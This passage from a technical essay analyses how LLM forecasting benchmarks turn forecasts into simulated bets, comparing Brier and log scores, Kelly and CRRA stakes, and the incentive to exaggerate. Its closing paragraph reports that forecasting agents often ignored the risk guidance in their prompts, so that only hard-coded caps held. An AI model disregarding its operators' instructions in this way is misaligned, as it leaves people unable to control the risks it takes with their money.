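The equation holds for each actual outcome, whatever the true probability, so it also holds for the average over any set of markets.

The scoring rule has to be proper. Under the plain distance |p − o|, a forecast of 1 beats a correct price of 60 cents on average, just as Bob beat Alice, but no bet at a correct price has a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove more generally that there is a betting rule that always turns a better score into a profit if and only if the score is strictly proper.

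### Ten markets

An example shows how much the stakes matter. Ten markets are all priced at 50 cents, and all resolve Yes. The forecaster gives Yes a probability of 0.48 in nine of them and 0.95 in the tenth. The average Brier score is 0.2436 for the forecaster and 0.25 for the market, so the forecaster is slightly more accurate.

| Stake | Nine forecasts of 0.48 | One forecast of 0.95 | Total profit |
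|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | −$4.50 | +$0.50 | −$4.00 |
| One dollar | −$9.00 | +$1.00 | −$8.00 |
| Proper bet, Brier score | −$0.18 | +$0.45 | +$0.27 |
| Proper bet, log score | −$0.36 | +$1.47 | +$1.11 |

With one contract per market, nine small disagreements on the wrong side outweigh one large disagreement on the right side. The Brier-sized rule buys only 0.04 of a No contract in each of the nine markets and 0.9 of a Yes contract in the tenth.

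The decomposition gives the same total of 0.27. Summed over the ten markets, the Brier scores are 2.5 for the market prices and 2.4361 for the forecaster, a gap of 0.0639. The squared disagreements add up to 9 × 0.02² + 0.45² = 0.2061. About three quarters of the profit therefore comes from the size of the disagreement, and the rest from the forecaster's greater accuracy.

The result also depends heavily on one outcome. If the tenth market had resolved No, the Brier-sized bets would have lost 63 cents, and the forecaster would have had a much worse Brier score than the market. The loss on the one-contract bets would have grown only from $4 to $5.

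The equation holds for actual outcomes, so a researcher who has the forecasts, prices and outcomes can calculate the profit from Brier-sized bets at fixed prices without simulating them. The average profit per market is the market's Brier score, minus the forecaster's, plus the average squared disagreement.

### How unique the proper bet is

Gu and colleagues also prove that the proper bet is the only robustly profitable rule, apart from two changes that don't affect whether it is profitable. Multiplying the bet by a positive number changes only the amount of profit. Adding the same number of contracts on every outcome leaves the profit unchanged, because a full set costs $1 and always pays $1. The proof compares how two betting rules behave as the forecast approaches the price.

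If bet size is ignored, a bettor in a single yes-or-no market can only buy Yes, buy No or stay out. The theorem doesn't distinguish between betting one contract, one dollar or the Kelly stake, because all three mean buying the same side as the proper bet. It only excludes rules that put the bettor on the wrong side, and an accurate forecaster can't lose in such a market anyway.

With three or more outcomes, a bet also has a direction, because the bettor must decide how much of each contract to hold relative to the others. The theorem then has real consequences, and it implies that even the Kelly stake can lose money for a forecaster who beats the market's Brier score. Here is such a case:

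| Outcome | Price | Forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cents | 15% | 1% |
| B | 80 cents | 70% | 50% |
| C | 15 cents | 15% | 49% |

The forecaster's squared errors, measured from the true probabilities, total 0.175, and the market's total 0.207. When the prices add up to $1, a Kelly bettor spends a share of the bankroll on each outcome equal to its forecast probability. With $100, the forecaster spends $15 on A, $70 on B and $15 on C, which buys 300, 87.5 and 100 contracts. The expected payout is $3 + $43.75 + $49 = $95.75, so the more accurate forecaster loses $4.25 on average.

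Subtracting 100 full sets of contracts shows why, as it leaves a purchase of 200 contracts on A and a sale of 12.5 contracts on B. The forecaster disagrees with the market by 10 percentage points on each, but the Kelly position in A is 16 times as large because A is much cheaper. The forecaster is wrong about A and right about B, so the Brier-sized proper bet, which holds 0.2 of a contract on each, loses 0.8 cents on A and gains 6 cents on B.

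The Kelly stake corresponds to a different score, the log score. In this example the forecaster does worse than the market on the log score because of the overpriced longshot. Anyone who beats the market's expected log score makes money on average with this Kelly rule, and for small disagreements its position is nearly proportional to the log-score proper bet. So the principle that accurate forecasters should make money doesn't determine a stake unless the bettor also specifies which score measures accuracy.

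Betting on only the largest disagreement fails for a similar reason. In the earlier example from Gu and colleagues, a bet on the 10-cent outcome alone lost 5 cents on average. The forecaster also disagreed by at least 50 points with the price of the 89-cent outcome, which was badly overpriced. Brier-sized bets on all three outcomes would have earned at least 72 cents on average, because the gain on the 89-cent outcome far exceeds the loss on the 10-cent one.

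Most benchmarks use a collection of yes-or-no markets, and the stakes across them also have a direction. With two markets, the true probabilities are a point in a square. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market if this point is closer to the pair of forecasts than to the pair of prices. The boundary is a straight line halfway between the two pairs, at right angles to the line joining them. A pair of bets breaks even along a straight line through the prices. If the boundary and the break-even line aren't parallel, they cross, and some true probabilities near the crossing make the more accurate forecaster lose money.

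The boundaries are parallel only if the stakes are proportional to the disagreements. Otherwise they cross, and the crossing falls inside the square when the disagreements are small, though it may fall harmlessly outside when they are large. So a simulation must stake the same multiple of p − q in every market if a better average Brier score is always to produce a profit. In the earlier example with four markets, one-contract bets lose 5 cents in total, while Brier-sized bets gain 1.7 cents.

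### What the profit measures

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market profits from a proper bet, but one who profits isn't necessarily more accurate. In the earlier example, the forecast is 0.9, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 0.6. The score gap is −0.08 and the squared disagreement is 0.16, so the Brier-sized bet earns 8 cents on average. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market still makes money if the deficit is smaller than the average squared disagreement. If the disagreements are all 10 percentage points, the deficit must be below 0.01.

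Such a profit has an exact meaning. Suppose someone mixes the forecast into the price by moving the price a fraction λ of the way towards it. The expected improvement on the price's Brier score is

λ × (expected profit of the proper bet) − λ² × (squared disagreement).

For a small λ, the profit term dominates, so a positive expected profit means that some mixture of price and forecast is more accurate than the price alone. The best weight on the forecast is the profit divided by twice the squared disagreement. For the forecast of 0.9, this weight is 0.08/0.32, or a quarter. Moving a quarter of the way from the price of 0.5 to the forecast gives 0.6, the true probability.

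Setting λ to 1 gives the score gap, which shows whether the forecast could replace the price. Profit shows whether the forecast could improve the price. A forecaster who knows one thing the market doesn't, but is careless about everything else, may make a profit while being less accurate than the market.

In terms of the errors from the previous section, the expected profit of a Brier-sized bet is

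2 × s_m × (s_m − ρ × s_e).

As before, this is positive if and only if the correlation between the forecaster's errors and the market's is below s_m/s_e. So when errors average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, the same forecasters make money with fixed stakes as with Brier-sized ones. Brier-sized bets earn π/2 (about 1.57) times as much per contract, because larger disagreements go with larger market errors on average. A forecaster who fails the condition loses 1.57 times as much per contract. When the errors follow some other pattern, who makes money can differ between the two rules, as in the ten markets, where the forecaster was wrong in the small disagreements and right in the large one.

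### Bets that change over time

An event can take weeks to resolve, and the forecast and the price both change in the meantime. Gu and colleagues extend the decomposition to two ways of trading during that period.

One approach is to place a new proper bet with each new forecast and hold every bet until the event resolves. The decomposition then applies to each bet separately. If the forecast and price stay the same for ten days, the trader ends up with ten times the position, so long-running questions count more than short ones.

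The other is to keep a position of 2(p − q) contracts and adjust it as p and q change. Here the next market price takes the place of the outcome. Suppose the price is 40 cents, the forecast is 0.55 and the next price is 45 cents. The trader holds 0.3 of a contract and gains 1.5 cents. The forecast misses the next price by 10 points, while the current price misses it by 5, so the score gap is −0.75 cents. Adding the divergence of 2.25 cents gives the profit of 1.5 cents.

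The profit from continual adjustment can therefore come from predicting what other traders will soon believe. For someone who wants to make money, this is as good as knowing the truth, and the result is visible within hours or days. But such profit is a weaker measure of forecasting, because a trader who correctly predicts that the market will move towards a mistake also makes money.

### Why dollar profit rewards exaggeration

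The expected profit of a Brier-sized bet at a fixed price is 2(p − q)(p* − q). If the true probability is above the price, this keeps rising until p reaches 1. The table shows it for a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 0.6, with all amounts in cents:

| Forecast | Score gap | Squared disagreement | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
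| 0.90 | −8 | 16 | 8 |
| 1.00 | −15 | 25 | 10 |

The honest forecast has the best score gap but earns a fifth as much as a forecast of 1, so the proper bet doesn't produce a proper score, despite its name. The log-score version is worse, because the stake grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1, and so does the expected profit.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Gu and colleagues define robust profitability as a yes-or-no property and say it doesn't concern the size of the profit. A forecaster who beats the market will make money on average, but the most profitable of these forecasters may not be the most accurate. With the numbers in the table, a forecast of 0.69 is only slightly better than the price, but it earns 3.8 cents, nearly twice as much as the correct forecast of 0.60.

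Language models that happen to overstate their disagreements earn more whenever they are on the right side. This distorts the ranking even if no model has information about the betting rule and so none can exaggerate on purpose. If developers used this profit as a training reward, the training would push forecasts towards 0 and 1.

Dividing the profit by the money staked removes part of the problem. If a forecaster doubles every disagreement with the market, the profit and the total stake both double, and the return stays the same. But a forecaster can still raise the expected return by hiding what they know about small mispricings. Take two markets at 50 cents with true probabilities of 0.60 and 0.52. Honest forecasts lead to stakes of 10 cents and 2 cents and an expected return of 17.3%. A forecaster who reports 0.50 in the second market stakes nothing there, which raises the expected return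 to 20%.

No other choice of stake avoids the conflict as long as the price is fixed and profit is counted in dollars. Two people who believe the probability is 0.6 and 0.9, both above the price, each expect a profit on every contract, so each wants to make whichever report buys more contracts. If reporting 0.9 buys more contracts than reporting 0.6, the person who believes 0.6 will exaggerate, and if it buys fewer, the person who believes 0.9 will understate. Both can be honest without giving up expected profit only if the two reports buy the same number.

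A dollar profit at fixed prices is therefore proper only if the stake is the same for every forecast on the same side of the price. But with such stakes, some forecasters who beat the market's average score lose money, as the ten markets show. A simulation at fixed prices therefore can't both reward honest reporting and guarantee that better accuracy makes money.

Hanson's market avoids the conflict because trades move the price. Starting from 50 cents, a trader with a belief of 0.6 who raises the price to 60 cents buys 0.2 of a contract at an average of 55 cents and expects to gain 1 cent. To raise the price to 70 cents, the trader must buy another 0.2 of a contract at an average of 65 cents. Each contract is still worth only 60 cents to the trader, so the second purchase has an expected loss of 1 cent, which cancels the gain.

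The price has to move by the right amount, however. Suppose it rises by c dollars for each contract bought. The expected profit from 2(p − q) contracts is then

2(p − q)(p* − q) − 2c(p − q)²,

which is largest when p − q = (p* − q)/(2c). The best report is the honest one only when c is one half, as it is in the Brier version of Hanson's market. If c is one quarter, someone who believes 0.6 should report 0.7. If c is 1, they should report 0.55. Multiplying every stake by 100 simply makes the right value of c a hundred times smaller. Adding realistic price impact to a simulation therefore reduces the reward for exaggeration, but it makes the result a proper score only if the market's depth happens to match the stakes.

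### Scoring the gap directly

If profit is proper only when the liquidity loss equals the divergence, a benchmark can skip the trades and report the score gap directly. *Foresight Arena* does this with its Alpha Score, the market's Brier score minus the agent's, averaged over all questions. An agent that moved the price to its forecast in a Brier version of Hanson's market would earn exactly this amount. Exaggerating a forecast lowers the expected Alpha Score, and copying the market price gives a score of zero.

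*Foresight Arena* justifies its choice partly by arguing that a record of trading profits mixes forecasting skill with bet size and timing, so the components of the Alpha Score can't be recovered from it. That is true of an account balance, but if the bets are Brier-sized and held to settlement, anyone who also has the forecasts and prices can get the Alpha Score by subtracting the average squared disagreement from the average profit. This subtraction removes the reward for exaggeration, but it doesn't reduce the noise from luck, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on how the events turn out.

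The two measures differ most clearly for an agent that copies the price and adds random noise. If events priced at q happen a fraction q of the time, this agent breaks even on average under any betting rule without trading costs, because the noise is as likely to pick the right side as the wrong one. But its Alpha Score is negative, at −0.01 when the noise is 10 percentage points up or down. Average betting returns therefore don't distinguish this agent from one that repeats the price, although its forecasts are worse.

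*Foresight Arena* also splits the score into two parts. Reliability measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies. For example, if events given 70% happen 60% of the time, the forecasts have a reliability error. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. An agent can beat the market by having a smaller reliability error, better resolution or both.

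A simulation with invented agents and 350 predictions illustrates the difference. One agent finished 0.0049 ahead of the market because its resolution was better (0.065 versus 0.058), even though its reliability error was larger. Another finished 0.0034 ahead with almost the same resolution as the market but a smaller reliability error. Prices on busy markets usually match the observed frequencies well, which leaves little to gain from reliability. An agent that beats such a market must do so mostly by knowing something the price doesn't reflect.

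Some researchers divide the two scores instead of subtracting them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with Manifold, a play-money prediction market, on about 200 questions. It used the market price on each model's training cutoff date so that the market would not have the advantage of later information. Every model was still less accurate than the market, with Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high, averaging 1.95.

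A ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on how difficult the questions are. Suppose the market is exactly right and a forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points. The difference in expected Brier score is 0.01 on any question. The ratio of the forecaster's expected score to the market's is 1.04 when the true probability is 50% and 1.21 when it is 95%, because the unavoidable part of the score is much smaller on the easier question. By this measure, the same forecaster would look worse on a benchmark with more predictable events.

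Ratios can also reward exaggeration. If a benchmark calculated the ratio for each question and then averaged the results, a forecaster who agreed with a market price of 80% would get the best expected score by reporting 98.5%. The market's own Brier score is large when the outcome is No, and dividing by it removes most of the forecaster's penalty for error. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* divides one average by another, so the incentive to exaggerate is very small with a couple of hundred questions.

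Neither the ratio of two Brier scores nor the difference between them shows whether a forecaster would have made money. If a model with twice the market's Brier score bets at fixed prices, with stakes proportional to its disagreement with the price, it profits only if its mean squared disagreement exceeds the market's Brier score. For a market score of 0.10, the root-mean-square disagreement must exceed about 32 percentage points.

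## How risk-aversion utilities set the stakes and change the ranking

Dollar profit rewards exaggeration because it counts every dollar equally, so a bettor who sees a bargain at a fixed price never has a reason to stop buying. In Hanson's market, the rising price gives the bettor a reason to stop. Risk aversion can do the same even at a fixed price, because each extra dollar won is worth less to the bettor than the last.

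### What γ measures

In the appendix on Prophet Arena's betting rule, Yang and colleagues describe this kind of bettor with the CRRA family of utilities,

U(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1,

where w is the bettor's wealth after the market resolves. An extra dollar adds about w^(−γ) to utility. At γ = 0 it is worth the same to everyone, at γ = 1 it is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at γ = 2 a quarter as much.

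The certainty equivalent converts utility back into money. If a coin flip leaves a bettor with either $2 or 50 cents, the average is $1.25, and a bettor with γ = 0 values the flip at that amount. The certainty equivalent falls to $1.125 at γ = 0.5, $1 at γ = 1, and 80 cents at γ = 2. So a bettor who starts with $1 would pay to take the flip at γ = 0.5, wouldn't care at γ = 1, and would pay to avoid it at γ = 2.

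The risk aversion is "relative" because only proportions matter. If both amounts in the coin flip were a thousand times larger, every certainty equivalent would be too, and someone with $1,000 would risk the same share of it as someone with $1. This makes the family convenient for benchmarks, which can give every market a budget of $1 without affecting the split. The budget still matters because it represents the bettor's entire wealth.

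### Splitting a dollar between Yes and No

Yang and colleagues give the bettor $1 per market, all of which must go on Yes or No contracts. The prices add up to $1. The best split follows in four steps:

1. Spend a dollars on Yes and 1 − a on No. The bettor ends up with W_Y = a/q if the event happens and W_N = (1 − a)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.
2. Choose a to maximise the expected utility under the forecast, p × U(W_Y) + (1 − p) × U(W_N).
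3. Moving a little money from No to Yes adds utility at the rate p × W_Y^(−γ)/q and removes it at the rate (1 − p) × W_N^(−γ)/(1 − q). At the best split the two rates are equal.
4. Rearranging gives

W_Y/W_N = (forecast odds / market odds)^(1/γ),

where the forecast odds are p/(1 − p) and the market odds are q/(1 − q).

The last line gives the betting rule. If the forecast and market agree, the ratio is 1 and the bettor ends up with the same wealth either way. If they disagree, the bettor shifts wealth towards the outcome whose forecast probability is higher than its market probability, and a larger γ makes this shift smaller. If K is the ratio, the bettor spends a fraction qK/(1 − q + qK) of the budget on Yes and the rest on No.

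One Yes contract and one No contract together cost $1 and always pay $1, so buying both is equivalent to holding cash. In the Macron market, with a forecast of 0.55 and a price of 40 cents, the odds ratio is 1.22/0.67, or 1.83. The table gives the stakes for several levels of risk aversion, and its last column gives the bettor's loss if the meeting doesn't happen.

| γ | Spent on Yes | Spent on No | Wealth if Yes | Wealth if No | Really at risk |
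|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $2.50 | $0.00 | 100% |
| 0.25 | $0.88 | $0.12 | $2.21 | $0.20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | $0.69 | $0.31 | $1.73 | $0.51 | 49% |
| 1 | $0.55 | $0.45 | $1.375 | $0.75 | 25% |
| 2 | $0.47 | $0.53 | $1.19 | $0.88 | 12% |
| 5 | $0.43 | $0.57 | $1.07 | $0.95 | 5% |

At γ = 0 the exponent 1/γ is infinite, so even the smallest disagreement puts the whole dollar on one side. This is Prophet Arena's standard rule. As γ grows, the split approaches 40 cents on Yes and 60 cents on No, which buys only matched pairs and is therefore not a bet. Yang and colleagues consider only values from 0 to 1, but the formula works for any positive γ.

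At γ = 1 the bettor spends p on Yes and 1 − p on No. Yang and colleagues describe this allocation as independent of the market price, but the amount at risk does depend on the price. If Yes cost 55 cents instead of 40, the same 55/45 split would buy one contract of each kind and leave nothing at risk. In the Macron market it buys 1.375 Yes contracts and 0.75 No contracts. Setting aside the 0.75 matched pairs leaves 0.625 of a Yes contract, which costs 25 cents, equal to the Kelly stake of (p − q)/(1 − q). At γ = 2 the bettor risks 12.4 cents, slightly less than half the Kelly stake.

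### Log wealth is the log-score gap

The Kelly split has a property that no other value of γ shares. The bettor ends up with p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of wealth is therefore

- log p − log q if the event happens
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't.

In both cases this is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. The equality holds for each outcome, so it also holds for any average. It extends to events with many outcomes if the bettor stakes on each outcome a fraction of their wealth equal to its forecast probability.

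Suppose the true probability in the Macron market is 0.45. The forecast of 0.55 is then on the right side of the 40-cent price but further from the true probability than the price is. The average payout from the Kelly split is 0.45 × $1.375 + 0.55 × $0.75, or $1.03. The average logarithm of the payout is −0.015, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 98.5 cents. The same bets therefore gain 3% in average dollars but lose 1.5% when measured by the logarithmic utility used to choose them. The forecast also has a worse expected log score than the price.

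For a set of markets, the certainty equivalent at γ = 1 is the geometric mean of the payouts. Ranking forecasters by it gives the same order as ranking them by average log score, because the market's score is the same for all of them. The simulation therefore adds nothing to the ranking, but it expresses the result in money and shows whether the forecaster beat the market price.

The identity also explains why the forecaster in the earlier three-outcome example lost money with Kelly stakes despite beating the market's Brier score. Kelly stakes reward an advantage in log score, and this forecaster had none. Gu and colleagues, who give a similar example, blame the Kelly rule's assumption that the forecast is the truth, but every stake that maximises expected utility under the forecast relies on that assumption.

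### Why realised utility rewards honesty

Suppose now that the evaluator keeps the same γ for both jobs, setting the stakes with it and then averaging the utility of the payouts. The resulting score is strictly proper for every γ above 0. The proof needs no calculus:

1. The forecast doesn't change what the bettor can afford. Any pair of payouts with q × W_Y + (1 − q) × W_N = 1 is available, whatever the forecaster reports.
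2. An honest report produces the pair that maximises expected utility under the forecaster's own belief.
3. A dishonest report produces some other affordable pair, so it can't do better.
4. For γ above 0 the utility curve bends, so there is only one best pair. Different reports also lead to different pairs, because the ratio W_Y/W_N rises with p. Any dishonest report therefore does strictly worse.

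The fourth step fails at γ = 0, because every report on the same side of the price leads to betting the whole dollar on the same contract. An honest report therefore scores the same as an exaggerated one, as with any fixed stake.

Scoring by utility also removes the conflict that dollar profit creates at fixed prices between honest reporting and a guarantee that better forecasts make money. A forecaster who copies the price ends every market with exactly $1, so anyone who beats the market on this score has a certainty equivalent above $1. A risk-averse bettor's mean payout is never below the certainty equivalent, so this forecaster also makes money on average. The guarantee applies only to the score for the chosen γ, and it doesn't make the size of the dollar profit a proper measure.

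Properness depends on using the same γ twice. If the simulation sets stakes with γ but values the payouts with a different degree of risk aversion, δ, the forecaster does best by reporting odds that satisfy

(reported odds / market odds) = (believed odds / market odds)^(γ/δ).

With a price of 50 cents and a belief of 0.6, the best report is 0.69 if the simulation uses Kelly stakes but values the payouts at δ = 0.5. As δ approaches 0, which values payouts in plain dollars, the best report approaches 1. If the simulation instead sets the stakes at γ = 0.5 and then takes logarithms of the payouts, the best report is 0.55. The exaggeration comes from the mismatch between the two exponents, and cautious stakes alone don't remove it.

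A related mismatch arises with human forecasters who are paid according to their scores. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out that ordinary proper scoring rules assume people maximise their expected score, and so are risk neutral about the payment. In 1969 Winkler proposed tailoring the rule to each person's utility. The CRRA split is an example of this, because a person who receives the actual payout from stakes set at their own γ maximises their expected utility by reporting honestly. Winkler's method still assumes that people weight each outcome's utility by its subjective probability, and experiments have found that they often don't.

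### The scoring rules that the utilities produce

The link between betting utilities and scoring rules is general. *Scoring Rules, Generalized Entropy, and Utility Maximization* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2008) derives it for the most common utilities in finance, including in markets where buying and selling prices differ. *Duality Between Maximization of Expected Utility and Minimization of Relative Entropy* (Nau, Jose and Winkler, 2009) adapts that work and adds some new material.

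Jose and colleagues' first betting problem is the one Yang and colleagues later used. A risk-averse bettor with beliefs p trades at prices q and can't spend more than the budget. Jose and colleagues label the utilities with a parameter β, equal to 1/γ, and adjust the units so that utility is 0 and its slope is 1 at the starting wealth. The bettor's maximum expected utility then measures how far p is from q, and they call it the pseudospherical divergence. The utility the bettor receives once the outcome is known is a scoring rule from the "weighted pseudospherical" family, with the market price as the baseline.

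Two members of the family are familiar scoring rules. At γ = 1, the rule is the log-score gap. At γ = 0.5 and a price of 50 cents, it is a rescaled spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). For a forecast of 0.9 at that price, the Kelly split (γ = 1) pays $1.80 if the event happens and 20 cents if it doesn't, and the logarithms of these payouts are the log-score gaps. The γ = 0.5 split pays about $1.98 or 2 cents, and the square roots of these payouts are proportional to the spherical scores, 0.994 and 0.110.

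The Brier score doesn't belong to this family, as Chen and Pennock note, so no choice of γ makes the $1 simulation reproduce it exactly. It comes from the second betting problem that Nau and colleagues discuss, in which the bettor has no fixed budget. The bettor pays for contracts out of money available now, which has constant value, and receives payouts later, which have diminishing value. With a square-root utility for the later money, the realised result is

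(market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) / (2q(1 − q)).

This is the ordinary score gap with extra weight on markets priced near 0 or 1. So the same level of risk aversion, γ = 0.5, produces a spherical rule or a Brier rule depending on where the money for the bet comes from. An evaluator who justifies a scoring rule by appealing to a hypothetical bettor therefore has to specify the bettor's budget as well as their risk aversion.

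When buying and selling prices differ, the market no longer implies a single probability. If Yes costs 42 cents and No costs 60, any probability from 40% to 42% fits the prices. Jose and colleagues proved that the bettor's best expected utility is then the divergence between the forecast and the nearest probability that fits. A bettor who forecasts 55% makes the same bet as if the price were 42 cents with no spread, and a bettor who forecasts 41% doesn't bet.

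Values of γ from different settings are easy to confuse. Chen and Pennock also connect a family of utilities with the weighted pseudospherical rules, but they use the market maker's utility. In their result, Hanson's log-score market corresponds to a market maker with exponential utility, the limit of their formula as γ goes to infinity. For the bettor with a $1 budget, the log score corresponds to logarithmic utility and γ = 1. The two results are consistent because the market maker is on the other side of the trade, and Nau and colleagues show that the exponential and logarithmic curves are reflections of each other.

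Such rules can also come from outside the CRRA family. *Weighted Scoring Rules and Convex Risk Measures* (Smith and Bickel, 2022) proves that every weighted scoring rule corresponds to an investor who maximises some certainty equivalent, and uses this result to build two broader classes of rules. Anyone who picks a proper score therefore also picks an attitude to risk, even if they never simulate a bet.

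### How γ changes the ranking of two forecasts

The table shows how much the choice can matter for the forecasts of 0.45 and 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 50 cents. It gives the average payout and the certainty equivalent of a $1 budget. The same γ sets the stakes and the certainty equivalent.

| γ | Mean payout, 0.45 | Mean payout, 0.9 | Certainty equivalent, 0.45 | Certainty equivalent, 0.9 |
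|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.800 | $1.200 | $0.800 | $1.200 |
| 0.25 | $0.924 | $1.200 | $0.906 | $1.013 |
| 0.5 | $0.960 | $1.195 | $0.951 | $0.820 |
| 1 | $0.980 | $1.160 | $0.975 | $0.747 |

The mean payout is higher for the 0.9 forecast than for the 0.45 forecast in every row. This would hold at any γ, since a bettor using 0.9 always bets on the underpriced side and one using 0.45 always bets against it. Risk aversion shrinks the bets, which only brings both averages closer to $1.

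The forecast of 0.9 has the higher certainty equivalent at γ = 0.25, but the forecast of 0.45 has the higher one at γ = 0.5. The ranking switches at a value just under 0.35. At γ = 0.5, the forecast of 0.9 leads the bettor to hold $1.98 if the event happens and 2 cents if it doesn't. The bettor believes the chance of near-ruin is 10%, but it is actually 40%, and a bettor with the same risk aversion who knew the true odds would not want the position. The forecast of 0.45 leads the bettor to bet on the wrong side, but the bet is small enough to leave 80 cents if the event happens and $1.20 if it doesn't.

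Even at γ = 0.25, where 0.9 still ranks first, its certainty equivalent is only 1.3 cents better than not betting. As γ rises, the certainty equivalent falls to a low of about 75 cents a little below γ = 1, then recovers to 83 cents at γ = 2. A more risk-averse bettor is hurt more by a bad bet of a given size but also bets less, and beyond the low point the second effect is stronger.

An approximation from finance shows where γ matters and where it doesn't. As Nau and colleagues explain, a gamble that is small relative to wealth is worth roughly its average minus a penalty proportional to its variance. For a bettor with $1, the penalty is γ/2 times the variance. Applied to the CRRA split, this gives

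certainty equivalent ≈ 1 + (market's expected Brier score − forecaster's) / (2γq(1 − q)).

For the forecast of 0.45, the expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.2625, so the formula predicts 97.5 cents at γ = 1 and 95 cents at γ = 0.5. The exact values in the table are 97.5 and 95.1 cents. When the bets are small, γ mostly rescales the result. Forecasters rank as they would on a Brier score gap that, like one-dollar stakes, gives more weight to longshots and near-certainties.

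The formula fails for the forecast of 0.9. It gives 84 cents at γ = 1 and 68 cents at γ = 0.5, but the exact values are 75 and 82 cents. The choice of γ therefore affects the ranking of bold forecasters most. It also matters when γ is very small, because even a mild disagreement then leads to a large bet.

The same effect appears in the realised payouts from the earlier example of ten markets, where the price was 50 cents and every event happened. The forecaster gave a probability of 0.48 in nine markets and 0.95 in the other. The certainty equivalent per dollar is 20 cents at γ = 0, 95 cents at γ = 0.25, $1.01 at γ = 0.5 and $1.03 at γ = 1. Raising γ therefore turns a large loss into a small gain, with the same forecasts.

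A benchmark that reports a "risk-averse return" therefore needs to state whether γ only sets the stakes or is also used to value the results. If γ only sets the stakes and the benchmark averages dollars, the forecast of 0.9 ranks first at every γ, and the score isn't risk-averse despite its label. Prophet Arena's published Average Return avoids the ambiguity because it uses γ = 0, where the mean payout and the certainty equivalent are equal. But anyone who took the stakes for γ = 1 from the paper's appendix and kept averaging dollars would have a score that rewards exaggerated forecasts, which the γ = 0 score doesn't.

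### Certain forecasts that turn out wrong

At γ = 1 and above, the utility of zero wealth is minus infinity. A forecaster who reports a probability of 1 or 0 bets the whole dollar on one side, so a single mistake makes their average utility minus infinity, however good their other forecasts were. Below γ = 1, the same mistake lowers the average by a finite amount.

Yang and colleagues use this to argue that a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on) can be more useful to a risk-averse person than a more accurate one. In their example, Yes and No each cost 50 cents and are equally likely to win. Forecaster A always reports 1 or 0 and is rarely wrong. Forecaster B reports 2/3 for three quarters of the events, two thirds of which happen, and correctly reports 0 for the rest. If A is wrong 1% of the time, it is far more accurate than B, with a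 Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.167. But under logarithmic utility, A's certainty equivalent is zero and B's is $1.24.

They add that a small change to the utility function would remove the infinite penalty and leave the conclusion intact, but the conclusion fails when A's mistakes are rare. At γ = 0.5, the certainty equivalents are $1.96 for A and $1.31 for B, and B comes out ahead only once A is wrong about one time in five. Keeping γ = 1 but limiting all forecasts to between 1% and 99% gives similar values, $1.89 for A and $1.24 for B. As long as ruin carries a finite penalty, A wins once its mistakes are rare enough, because its results approach a guaranteed $2.

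Which forecaster is better therefore depends on whether the person using the forecasts would stake everything on a reported certainty, and most people would not. A benchmark that uses γ = 1 or more should publish the limits it puts on extreme forecasts, because moving the upper limit from 99% to 99.9% can change a ranking as much as changing γ would.

### Which γ to use

The argument for γ = 0 is that a $1 bet is small relative to the bettor's wealth. CRRA utility applies to a person's whole wealth, but the simulation treats the $1 as if it were all the bettor had. A bettor with logarithmic utility and $100 would have a Kelly stake of $25 in the Macron market. If they could put at most $1 into any one market, they would stake the full dollar, and would do so for any forecast above 0.406. A risk-averse person with many small opportunities can therefore behave almost exactly as if γ were 0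 in each of them. Prophet Arena's flat $1 stake describes such a person's bets reasonably well, but it takes into account only whether a forecast is above or below the price.

One practical advantage of γ = 1 is that the result is a standard accuracy score, which anyone can check without simulating a trade. Another is that it treats combined questions consistently. When the forecast is correct, the expected gain in log wealth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forecast and price. Nau and colleagues note that this is the only measure of distance that adds up across independent questions and also gives the same total when one question is split into stages. For example, a bettor can bet on a three-way race all at once, or first on whether candidate A wins and then, if A loses, on B against C. At γ = 1, betting optimally at each stage leads to the same final wealth as betting optimally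 on all three at once. At other values the two generally differ, so a benchmark's results would depend partly on how the exchange divided its questions.

A third possibility is to take γ from whoever will use the forecasts. In *Rationalization of investment preference criteria*, Pézier argues that investors should rank opportunities by certainty equivalent, and that a proper assessment must consider the investor's attitude to risk and the alternatives available. He finds most common risk-adjusted measures incompatible with any sensible utility function. This is good advice for a fund or company that bets with a known budget, where the right γ is its own, but a public benchmark has no such user to take γ from.

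The Sharpe ratio, which Yang and colleagues report alongside Average Return to allow for volatility, contains no γ, but it can rank a better bet below a worse one. A bet that gains either 50 cents or $1, with equal chances, has a ratio of 3. If the larger gain rises to $3, the ratio falls to 1.4. No utility function that increases with money would rank the second bet below the first.

Any choice of γ can be criticized for mixing risk preference with forecasting skill. The models in these simulations supply only probabilities, so if one model ranks above another at γ = 0.25 and below it at γ = 0.5, the reversal reflects the evaluator's risk preference rather than a difference in forecasting skill.

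The objection is right about the reversal, but it applies to ordinary scores as well. By Smith and Bickel's result, the Brier score and the log score each correspond to some investor's attitude to risk, and they too can rank two flawed forecasters differently. Properness also means that someone who reports the true probabilities has the best expected score at every γ above 0, so attitude to risk can only affect the order of forecasters who are wrong in different ways.

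When the model chooses the stakes itself, its own appetite for risk also affects the returns, and that effect is much harder to separate from forecast quality. Instructions don't reliably control this appetite. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that only hard-coded risk controls held, such as a 15% cap on the share of the portfolio in any one market, while agents frequently ignored guidance about risk in their prompts. A γ that the evaluator fixes in advance at least applies equally to every model, and anyone with the forecasts and prices can recalculate the results with a different value.

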